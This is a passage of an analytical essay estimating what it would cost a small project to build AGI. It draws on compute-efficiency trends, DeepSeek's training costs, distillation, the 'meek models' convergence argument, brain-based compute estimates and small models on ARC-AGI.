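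Cotra's figure came mainly from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers had no narrow, clearly scored test to work on directly, as they did for image recognition.

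According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra should have adjusted the other way. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains. Frontier models were attempting much harder tasks, which left more room for improvement. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and the blogger Nostalgebraist criticised her at the time for relying on a single study. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, later pointed out that she had used a fixed value for this input, which understated the model's uncertainty.

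The table shows how much the error affects the cost, assuming chips rented at $2 an hour, 25 per cent utilisation and six years of progress since 2020.

| Requirement with 2020 methods | No progress | 1.3 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | $2.2 trillion | $460 billion | $3 billion |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | $2.2 million trillion | $460,000 trillion | $3,000 trillion |

At the measured rate, a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP is now within reach of several companies, but one of 10³⁶ is still out of reach for everyone. When Crox put the newer measurements into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to about 2030. The measurements corrected how fast developers are approaching the model's requirement, but the date also assumes that the requirement is right, which is as uncertain as before.

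Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach because he distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant. The blog post's author thinks no such change had happened by early 2026. The closest was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they compute for longer before answering. This arguably gives Yudkowsky partial support, because developers can now improve a model's performance by paying for more computation after training, so the price of the training run covers less of the total cost.

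Some evidence suggests that the requirement is towards the lower end of Cotra's range. By early 2026, AI systems could handle many tasks that take people hours, though their developers had trained them largely on predicting the next token, which has a very short horizon. Cotra had reported that several researchers thought it plausible that such prediction would make up most of the training cost. That now looks more likely than the hypothesis that a model must practise on examples lasting months. But AGI would have to do much more than tasks that take people hours.

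If AGI requires relatively little compute and methods improve quickly, a small project would eventually be able to afford to train it. Under the table's assumptions, $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If methods keep improving threefold a year and chip prices stay the same, that will be enough to meet a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2029, and one of 10³⁶ FLOP in about 2042. At Cotra's slower rate of improvement, the dates are 2058 and 2111. The calculation leaves out experiments and salaries, and assumes a small project can use every improvement, including any that the leading companies keep secret.

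Better methods lower the price for rich developers too. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that can spend a hundred times as much on a run reaches any given level of capability about four years earlier. A small project could still build AGI by using better methods, but it would be catching up with someone else unless the richer companies had stopped or missed something.

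## DeepSeek and the cost of catching up, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as the best American models from earlier that year. DeepSeek said V3 cost $5.576 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. Investors around the world sold technology shares because they worried that cheap models would threaten companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The reported cost also revived hope that a small project could keep up with the frontier.

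DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, so the run took about 57 days. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek's report, as quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, says the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it matters.

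The reported size of the run is believable. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported.

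GPT-4's final run, priced in the same way, took about 51 million chip-hours, or 18 times as many. The ratio has two parts:

operations: 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ = about 6

speed achieved per chip: 3.3 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ = about 3

DeepSeek's methods therefore account for a factor of about six, and the rest came from chips that did three times as much work at the same assumed rental price. The two runs were more than two years apart.

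### What R1 added

DeepSeek did not say what R1 had cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model. The breakdown is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on 512 chips for 198 hours, and then R1 itself on the same chips for 80 hours. Preparing examples for R1 took another 5,000 chip-hours:

(512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000) × $2 = about $294,000

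Most of this paid for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero was rewarded for correct final answers and for following the required format. It did not need human-written reasoning to copy. During training, its score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

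The $294,000 for R1 came on top of about $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips. News reports compared the figure with the cost of OpenAI's "foundational model training", which Sam Altman had put at much more than $100 million, but this compares the last stage of one model with the most expensive stage of another. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which the later training brings out.

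DeepSeek has since spent more on this last stage. R1's reinforcement learning cost about 5 per cent as much as V3's training. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported spending more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost on this stage. It also wrote that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation, and that the company planned to use more.

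### The chips behind the run

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021 and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. The chips and their share of the servers and network would have cost about $300 million, based on Cottier and colleagues' method.

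Patel and colleagues believed that by January 2025 DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including some 10,000 H800s. They estimated its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. If they are right, V3's final training run used 4 per cent of those chips for two months.

These numbers are much less certain than the cost of the run. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, and Patel and colleagues refer readers to their own firm's commercial product for the detailed count. In the same article, they say they are confident of only more than $500 million in hardware, less than a third of their main estimate. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, so not all the money went on AI research. Dario Amodei's figure of about $1 billion for DeepSeek's hardware, reported by BGR, relies on the same unconfirmed count of 50,000 chips, so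 it is not independent support. Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the amount would reveal a larger stock of chips, but the amount it later published needed only 512 chips.

DeepSeek's research budget can also be estimated from the cost of V3's final training run. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of research compute. If V3's run took a similar share of DeepSeek's compute for one year, that year's compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. Patel and colleagues put the staff at about 150. At an assumed $300,000 each, staff would add $45 million, for a total of $70 million to $103 million.

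So a single year of work at DeepSeek may have cost no more than the limit for a small project, if DeepSeek had rented the machines. But V3 drew on research from earlier years, including multi-head latent attention, a method that greatly reduces the memory a model needs when it answers. Patel and colleagues say the method took a team several months to develop. Counting the chips that High-Flyer had bought, DeepSeek almost certainly spent well over $100 million over its whole life.

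### Amodei's reply

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, responded within days that DeepSeek had done nothing unusual. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his reasoning that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. By that trend, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal".

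He also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he was comparing with V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train (quoted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*). If this means $20 million to $50 million, an eighth of it is $2.5 million to $6.3 million, a range that includes V3's price.

Amodei was defending his own company against a competitor and arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and he would not give an exact cost for Sonnet. But other figures support the trend he described. The cost fell from about $100 million for GPT-4 in mid-2022 to $5.6 million for V3 at the end of 2024, or by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Since V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most tests, the cost of matching GPT-4 probably fell faster.

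In the same essay, Amodei predicted that making AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. This is consistent with his view of V3, because a given level of capability can get cheaper to reach even as developers spend more to build the next, more capable models.

### GPT-2 for $73

The price of reproducing GPT-2 gives the longest record of how quickly old capabilities become cheap. OpenAI trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that the run cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. In July 2024 he reproduced the model on eight Nvidia H100s in 24 hours for $672. By the end of January 2026, his open-source program nanochat could use eight H100s for three hours, at a cost of about $73, to train a model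 that beat GPT-2's average score on a standard set of tests.

$43,000 ÷ $73 = about 590, or 2.5 times cheaper each year for seven years

Karpathy used the same kind and number of chips in 2024 and 2026, so faster hardware cannot explain the last part of the fall. Chip time fell eightfold in a year and a half, which means that better methods and data cut it almost fourfold a year. This estimate is rough because he judged the two reproductions by different tests and had not tried as hard to save time in 2024.

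Anyone reproducing GPT-2 in 2026 has advantages that its developers lacked, including a public design, public improvements that hundreds of other people have found since, and large collections of text already filtered for quality. Karpathy also had a known score to beat and could stop as soon as his model passed it, whereas OpenAI did not know in 2019 how good a model of that size could become. The $73 does not include the cost of developing the methods or preparing the text.

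DeepSeek had the same kind of help with R1. OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish how it worked. R1 matched it on many tests four months later. Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek caught up quickly because the approach was new and small amounts of reinforcement learning still brought large gains. They expected followers to take longer as leaders spent more on reinforcement learning.

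### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model to predict them. The weaker model gets a worked solution to each problem instead of finding one by trial and error.

DeepSeek tested how much this saves. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 per cent on the same mathematics competition after DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 73 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers from R1. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its distilled models, and their cost does not include the cost of R1 itself.

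Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had used some outputs from OpenAI's models in its training, which OpenAI's terms forbid. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek has denied that R1's success depended on those outputs. If Patel and colleagues are right, OpenAI paid for part of what made V3 and R1 good. A follower can save money this way only if the leading company allows it or fails to stop it. The leader can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are or hiding its model's reasoning.

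Early in 2025, several groups used distillation to produce reasoning models for far less than DeepSeek had spent. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained s1 on 1,000 questions with answers from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and cost less than $50. A group at Berkeley made Sky-T1 for less than $450, using about 17,000 answers from a reasoning model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Both groups started with Qwen2.5-32B, a finished language model that Alibaba gives away.

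| Model | Advertised cost | Model underneath | Cost of the model underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | under $50 | Qwen2.5-32B | about $8 million |
| Sky-T1 | under $450 | Qwen2.5-32B | about $8 million |
| R1 | $294,000 | V3 | $5.6 million |

Alibaba has not published the cost of Qwen2.5-32B, so the $8 million is an estimate based on Olmo 3.1, an open model of the same size. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, training Olmo 3.1 on 6.1 trillion tokens took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million. Alibaba trained its model on 18 trillion tokens, about three times as many. The advertised $50 was less than 0.001 per cent of the estimated cost.

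Even the $50 covers only the run that worked. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its open models, shows how much experimenting the later stages of training can take. To choose a single setting, the learning rate, the institute's researchers trained four versions on 256 chips each for 36 hours. At $2 per chip per hour, this comes to about $74,000, mostly for versions they did not keep.

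Other cheap models follow the same pattern. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a cost of about $4,500 for DeepScaleR, whose developers started from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The paper argues that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model choose among things it can already do. If so, someone with a few hundred dollars can bring out an ability that another developer has already paid for, but cannot create one that the pretrained model lacks.

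### A thousand dollars against the frontier

A small project might still catch up without using another developer's model if it waited long enough. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the most careful case for this. It compares two developers who both start with a budget of $1,000. One never spends more than that on a run, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year, as frontier developers did between 2010 and 2022. For both, methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, and chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar.

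Both developers' losses follow the same scaling law. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of effective compute C:

L = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The cheap developer's effective compute grows by 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.92 times a year. The rich one's grows by 3.92 × 3.6 = 14.1 times. A thousand dollars buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, which leaves 0.85 of removable loss. After t years the gap between the two models is:

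gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.1^(−0.155t))

The gap starts at zero and widens while the rich developer's loss falls faster. It stops widening when both losses fall at the same speed, because the rich developer has by then removed so much of its loss that little remains to gain. Setting the two speeds equal gives:

ln 3.92 × 3.92^(−0.155t) = ln 14.1 × 14.1^(−0.155t)

t = ln(ln 14.1 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.6) = 0.66 ÷ 0.199 = 3.3 years

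In *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, Murray reports a peak after roughly five years. The paper's formula and values do not give five years, although a somewhat smaller exponent would. The exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' older scaling law, 0.057, puts the peak at about nine years.

| Year | Rich developer's budget | Removable loss, $1,000 model | Removable loss, rich developer's model | Gap |
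|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $71,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $370 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $130 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

By year 20 the rich developer would have to spend more than the world produces in a year, so the last row is not a realistic forecast. The argument does not depend on it, because Gundlach and colleagues also modelled a case in which spending stops growing after five years and found that this made little difference to the gap.

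The frontier's lead over a developer with a fixed budget takes the same time to peak whatever the budget, so the date of the peak depends on when a run of that size was last at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues date the $1,000 run to 2017, which puts the peak in 2020. GPT-4's final run cost about $100 million in rented chips in 2022. For a developer who can always afford one run of that size, the frontier's lead should therefore have been greatest around the end of 2025 and should now be shrinking. A small project could spend nearly that much on a run.

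### If the best methods stay secret

The cheap developer gains ground only because it shares in everyone else's improvements. Counting methods and chips together, the cost of training GPT-2 fell by a factor of 2.5 a year rather than 3.92. Using 2.5 in the formula moves the peak from 3.3 years to 4.4 and raises the largest gap from 0.20 to about 0.27.

Secrecy would matter more. If the rich developer kept every new method to itself and the cheap one gained only from better chips, the gap would peak at 0.55 after 5.8 years, almost three times as large. The cheap developer would take 13 years to halve its removable loss, compared with a little over three if methods are public.

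The truth lies somewhere between these cases. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Allen Institute publish a great deal, and Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately. But the leading American companies publish much less than they did when GPT-2 was new. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) accepts that secret methods could slow a low-budget developer considerably, but says the developer still eventually catches up on loss as long as shared progress does not stop completely. That is mathematically correct, but catching up could take several decades, and the project would have to pay its staff throughout.

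Some methods also help large runs more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues treat this as extra spending by the rich developer, which widens its lead in the years before convergence but doesn't prevent convergence in the end.

### When a small gap in loss matters

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is not what people buy models for. To interpret the gap in loss between two models, Gundlach and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees the probabilities both models assign to each token of ordinary text. With a gap of 0.20, this observer needs about 13 tokens on average to tell with 95 per cent confidence which model is better. When the gap shrinks to 0.012, the observer needs about 220.

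Most tokens are easy to predict, and a few account for most of the difficulty. A model that gets one step wrong in a long proof can assign nearly the same probabilities as a perfect model to almost every token, yet its proof is worthless. Gundlach and colleagues say that tiny differences in average loss may therefore hide large differences in ability. They are also unsure whether their argument holds once models learn from their own attempts, as R1-Zero did, instead of from human text.

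Fogelson and colleagues work out when convergence in loss leads to convergence in other measures. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually disappears and "mighty" if it does not. Every measure with a maximum is meek. On a fixed test, for example, both models approach 100 per cent. A measure without a maximum is nearly always mighty, unless it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

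A gap in ability can look small or large depending on the measure. Suppose a task consists of many separate steps, and a model fails at each with probability ε. The longest task it will finish half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. If a low-budget model fails 1 per cent of steps and a high-budget model fails 0.1 per cent, those tasks have about 69 and 690 steps. Some years later, the failure rates might be 0.01 per cent and 0.0001 per cent. The gap on single steps has then shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to about a hundredth of a point, too small to notice, but the longest tasks the models will finish half the time have about 6,900 and 690,000 steps.

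Real steps are not independent, and a good model corrects some of its mistakes, so the numbers are only an illustration. But Fogelson and colleagues find the same pattern when they extend measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates AI systems by how long their tasks take a skilled person. They imagine a cheap model that was level with the frontier at the time of GPT-4. Its gap with the frontier on four-minute tasks grows and then disappears, while the gap in the length of tasks it can handle keeps growing.

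AGI, as defined here, is a threshold, so improving a system that has already crossed it does not make it more of an AGI. In chess, for example, the strongest programs still improve with more compute, but a cheap phone has long been able to beat the world champion. On this reading, the meek-models argument supports the claim that a small project could one day build AGI, but not that it could be first, because the richer developer is ahead in every year of the model. Fogelson and colleagues note that rewards for being first would always go to that developer, however small its lead.

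The evidence from actual models is thin. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use with the best at any price, and found that their scores on a general knowledge test had converged. That result concerns the price of using a model, which can be low even if the model was very expensive to train. When the researchers instead grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call this evidence inconclusive.

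### How far behind, and at what price

Estimates of how quickly the price of a given capability falls differ more than they first appear to. The last column shows how long a developer would have to wait to match the leader's capability for a tenth of what the leader spent, if the rate held.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it covers | Wait for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | whole price of a run | 2.5 years |
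| Epoch AI | 3 | methods only | 2.1 years |
| GPT-4 to V3, calculated above | 3.5 | whole price of a run | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.9 | methods and chips | 1.7 years |
| Amodei, quoted by Data Center Dynamics | 4 | whole price of a run | 1.7 years |
| Patel and colleagues | 4 to 10 | methods only | 1 to 1.7 years |

Patel and colleagues attribute the tenfold figure to Amodei, although the essay that Data Center Dynamics quotes gives about fourfold. The other estimates are fairly close, but they don't all measure the same thing. For example, a rate of 3 for methods alone would be more than 4 once cheaper chips were included. GPT-2's rate may be slower because the model is small and old, and researchers have been looking for efficiency at a much larger scale. The rates are also averages over several years, and a single new method can bring many months' savings at once.

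Open models now trail the frontier by much less than these waiting times. Amodei thought V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that open models were four to seven months behind on computer security tasks.

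Lags this short suggest that catching up is expensive, though they are often taken to show the opposite. If prices fall fourfold a year, waiting four months cuts the cost of a run by a factor of only 1.6, and waiting seven months by 2.2. If prices fall tenfold a year, the factors are 2.2 and 3.8. A follower only four months behind must therefore have spent a large fraction of what the leader spent on its run, or saved money in ways the leader could not, such as distillation. The open models may also be further behind than they seem, because their developers know the public tests in advance, and tests with a maximum score make any two good models look alike.

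The companies that make the leading open models spend heavily. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million on research compute in a single year, and DeepSeek could use a hedge fund's computers. A project with $100 million in total could not fund any of these research programmes for long, but it could download the resulting models for free, a few months behind the frontier.

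## New methods as a cheap route to AGI, 2022 to 2026

A small project that uses the leading developers' methods will stay behind them, because they can run the same methods on more chips. To reach AGI first, it needs a method the leaders lack that works with far less compute. The main reason to think such a method exists is the human brain, which learns to talk, reason and plan with less computation than developers now use to train a single model.

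### The price of a human education

Everything a brain computes while a person learns comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies advanced AI. This matches Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over roughly thirty years. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the same amount of computing costs:

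chip-hours = 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = about 690,000

cost = 690,000 × $2 = about $1.4 million

The rental terms make little difference. Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and rent give a cost of $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Stopping at eighteen years instead of thirty would cut the cost by 40%.

The brain's speed is much less certain. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second would lower the cost to about $140,000. Forethought compares human learning with the first AI able to take over AI research, which it assumes will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, or $14 billion at the same rental price. It thinks human learning could be between a hundred and a million times as efficient as that AI's training. If all of this uncertainty were about the brain, human learning would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP and cost between $14,000 and $140 million. The upper figure is already too much for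 a small project.

A machine may also need to match the brain's memory. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. The chips priced here hold about 80 gigabytes each, so a network with as many connections would need about 1,250 of them. They could finish the run in 23 days for the same $1.4 million, but only if moving data between chips did not slow them down much.

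A machine might also learn more efficiently than a brain does. Forethought notes that a person takes in about a billion pieces of information in thirty years, counting one per second, which is very little for 10¹⁴ synapses. Under the rule Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models, a smaller network trained for longer could perform as well with far less compute. Forethought guesses that the saving is between tenfold and 100,000-fold, but says the rule may not apply to brains. However, evolution shaped the brain's hardware and learning method together, and today's chips may be poorly suited to that method. Going from 10²⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP would also be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, much larger than any on record. GPT-2's training efficiency, one of the fastest cases, improved a hundredfold in three years.

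The $1.4 million pays for one successful run by someone who already knows the method. Evolution found the brain's method by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, and Cotra estimated the computation involved at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The brain's learning algorithm has to fit in the genome, which Forethought says limits it to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A method can therefore be short and cheap to use but extremely hard to find.

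People can search more intelligently than evolution, but nobody knows how much a search would cost. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole project would need $6 million to $15 million of compute. But those companies were improving a method that already worked. A project looking for a new method could spend $100 million on about 70 full-sized tests, or on 70,000 tests a thousandth of the size, with nothing left for salaries. It has a good chance only if researchers can identify the right idea from the small tests.

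### A brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks a small group with a few chips could build the first superintelligence, an AI far better than people in nearly every field. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he revives the view that Yudkowsky defended against Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky stressed that an AI could improve itself, but Byrnes expects AI's abilities to rise very fast even without that, because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack.

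Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it starts out almost random and learns nearly everything. The genome is small, and evolution had little time to change the brain after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans have used the same design to learn farming, science and rocket building, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. No theory of how the cortex works has produced a program that can do what it does, so he concludes that researchers are missing at least one important idea about learning.

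Byrnes guesses that a machine with this kind of algorithm could learn to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If GPT-4 is the comparison, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the estimate for human learning and would cost about $28,000 in rented chips. He also expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, and doing that much computation in that time would require about 40 rented chips.

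He thinks the remaining research would also be cheap. He expects superintelligence within two years of the new kind of AI first doing something impressive, after zero to 30 more person-years of work. At $300,000 a person-year, the assumption used earlier for DeepSeek's staff, that work would cost at most $9 million. He contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. His project would also need no customers, since it would not have to keep raising money for more chips.

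In Byrnes's scenario, most of the work comes before the 30 person-years begin. He says that getting a brain-like AI to do anything impressive will be hard, and that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem. He also expects the final group to draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers by other people. If he is right, a small project could finish the job, but the total cost would be large, and universities and governments would have paid most of it. It would still be fair to call the final project small, since the Wright brothers and the discoverers of fission also built on other people's work. But a donor could not get AGI by giving $10 million to a good team at just any time.

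Byrnes explains the sudden jump by comparing two ways of learning. A language model imitates text that people wrote, so it becomes useful quickly but does not easily go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out from experience, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. It would be useless for a long time, but the same way of learning that brought it to human level would soon take it further. He cites deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created one among themselves.

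AlphaGo Zero is a favourable example because it could play millions of games against itself at almost no risk, and the rules determined who had won each one. A scientist or company founder may wait years for an experiment or a business to succeed, and has far fewer attempts to learn from. Cotra represented this problem with her horizon length, and a brain-like AI would still face it after reaching human level. Byrnes would answer that people face it too, and that a machine that thinks faster and can share what its copies learn would handle it better.

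Another objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as examples of things people could have invented much earlier. He also notes that mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, though the proof may be short. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered, but not that a poor group is more likely than a rich one to find them.

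Partial versions of a good method are a greater problem for Byrnes. Neural networks recognised handwriting and then photographs long before they could write essays, and each success brought in more money and people. If a brain-like method also improved in stages, large companies would notice and take over the work before it reached human level. Byrnes replies that language models are now so capable that nobody will pay attention to a weaker rival until it can do something they cannot. This makes secrecy easier, but makes it harder for a small group to know that it is on the right track.

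Byrnes also expects that language models will never reach AGI, though he says he does not argue for this in the essay. His test for AGI is whether an AI could start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If language models can eventually do that, a cheap brain-like method might still exist, but language models would have reached AGI first. If they can't, the brain-like method could still be far off. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably five to 25 years away.

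### Carmack and the short program

John Carmack, the programmer of the video game *Doom*, reached a similar conclusion from the length of the code. Clark (2022), in *The code for AGI will be simple*, quotes him as saying that AGI will take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", so one person could conceivably write it. Clark reports that Carmack put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60 per cent.

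Byrnes may well be right that the program would be short. Karpathy's nanochat, which trains a model better than GPT-2, has only several thousand lines. But a short program can still be expensive to run. A few thousand lines can use 20,000 chips for months, and most of a language model's knowledge is in its parameters, which no programmer writes. A short program would make AGI cheap only if it also needed little compute, as he believes, and if people did not have to try thousands of other short programs first.

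Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in August 2022, according to an interview quoted in Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI*. It later hired Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. TechSpot's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* reports that Sutton described 2030 as a target for a prototype that shows signs of life. This is a much more modest goal than finished AGI.

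In 2025 Keen demonstrated a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and plays it with a mechanical joystick. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) explains that Carmack wanted to get away from simulated games, which behave as if the player and the game took turns. A real console keeps running while the program computes its next move, and the joystick responds with a delay. The experiment tests a real weakness of existing methods, but it is an early step, since DeepMind's program had learned to play simulated Atari games twelve years earlier.

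### Two small networks and a set of puzzles

The clearest recent successes for tiny models came on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an average online worker solves 77 per cent of a public set from the first version, and that about 75 per cent of people who try a puzzle from the harder ARC-AGI-2 solve it.

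In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, announced a network with only 27 million parameters that solved 41 per cent of the public puzzles in the first version. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the network was trained on about 1,000 examples and describes its design as brain-inspired. One part of the network handles slow planning while another handles fast, detailed computation. After each round, the network produces an answer and either stops or feeds that answer back in to improve it.

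ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model on puzzles that are not available online and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model solved 32 per cent of the hidden puzzles from the first version of the benchmark and 2 per cent of those from ARC-AGI-2. The runs cost $148.50 and $201 respectively, including both training and answering. The first took nine and a quarter hours, and its cost is what eight chips would cost for that time at $2 an hour each.

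ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to see what mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size, with no special tuning, came within about five percentage points of the brain-inspired network. Repeatedly correcting the answer helped much more. One round of correction added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The correction mattered mainly during training, since a network trained with many rounds did better even when it had only one pass to answer.

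The training material was even more important. The system trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it would have to solve, though not on the answers it would have to produce, along with rotated, flipped and recoloured copies. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training material, the score on the public set fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. So the network had learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. It also identified each puzzle by a code number and could not attempt a puzzle whose number it had not seen in training.

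The Tiny Recursive Model, which its author built from Sapient's design, has only 7 million parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A single small network updates its working notes several times, then revises its answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the model's score to solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters, and solves 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 without any earlier training.

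| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% | not given |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| OpenAI's o3 (medium), May 2025 | not published | 53% | 3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | not published | not given | 92.5% |

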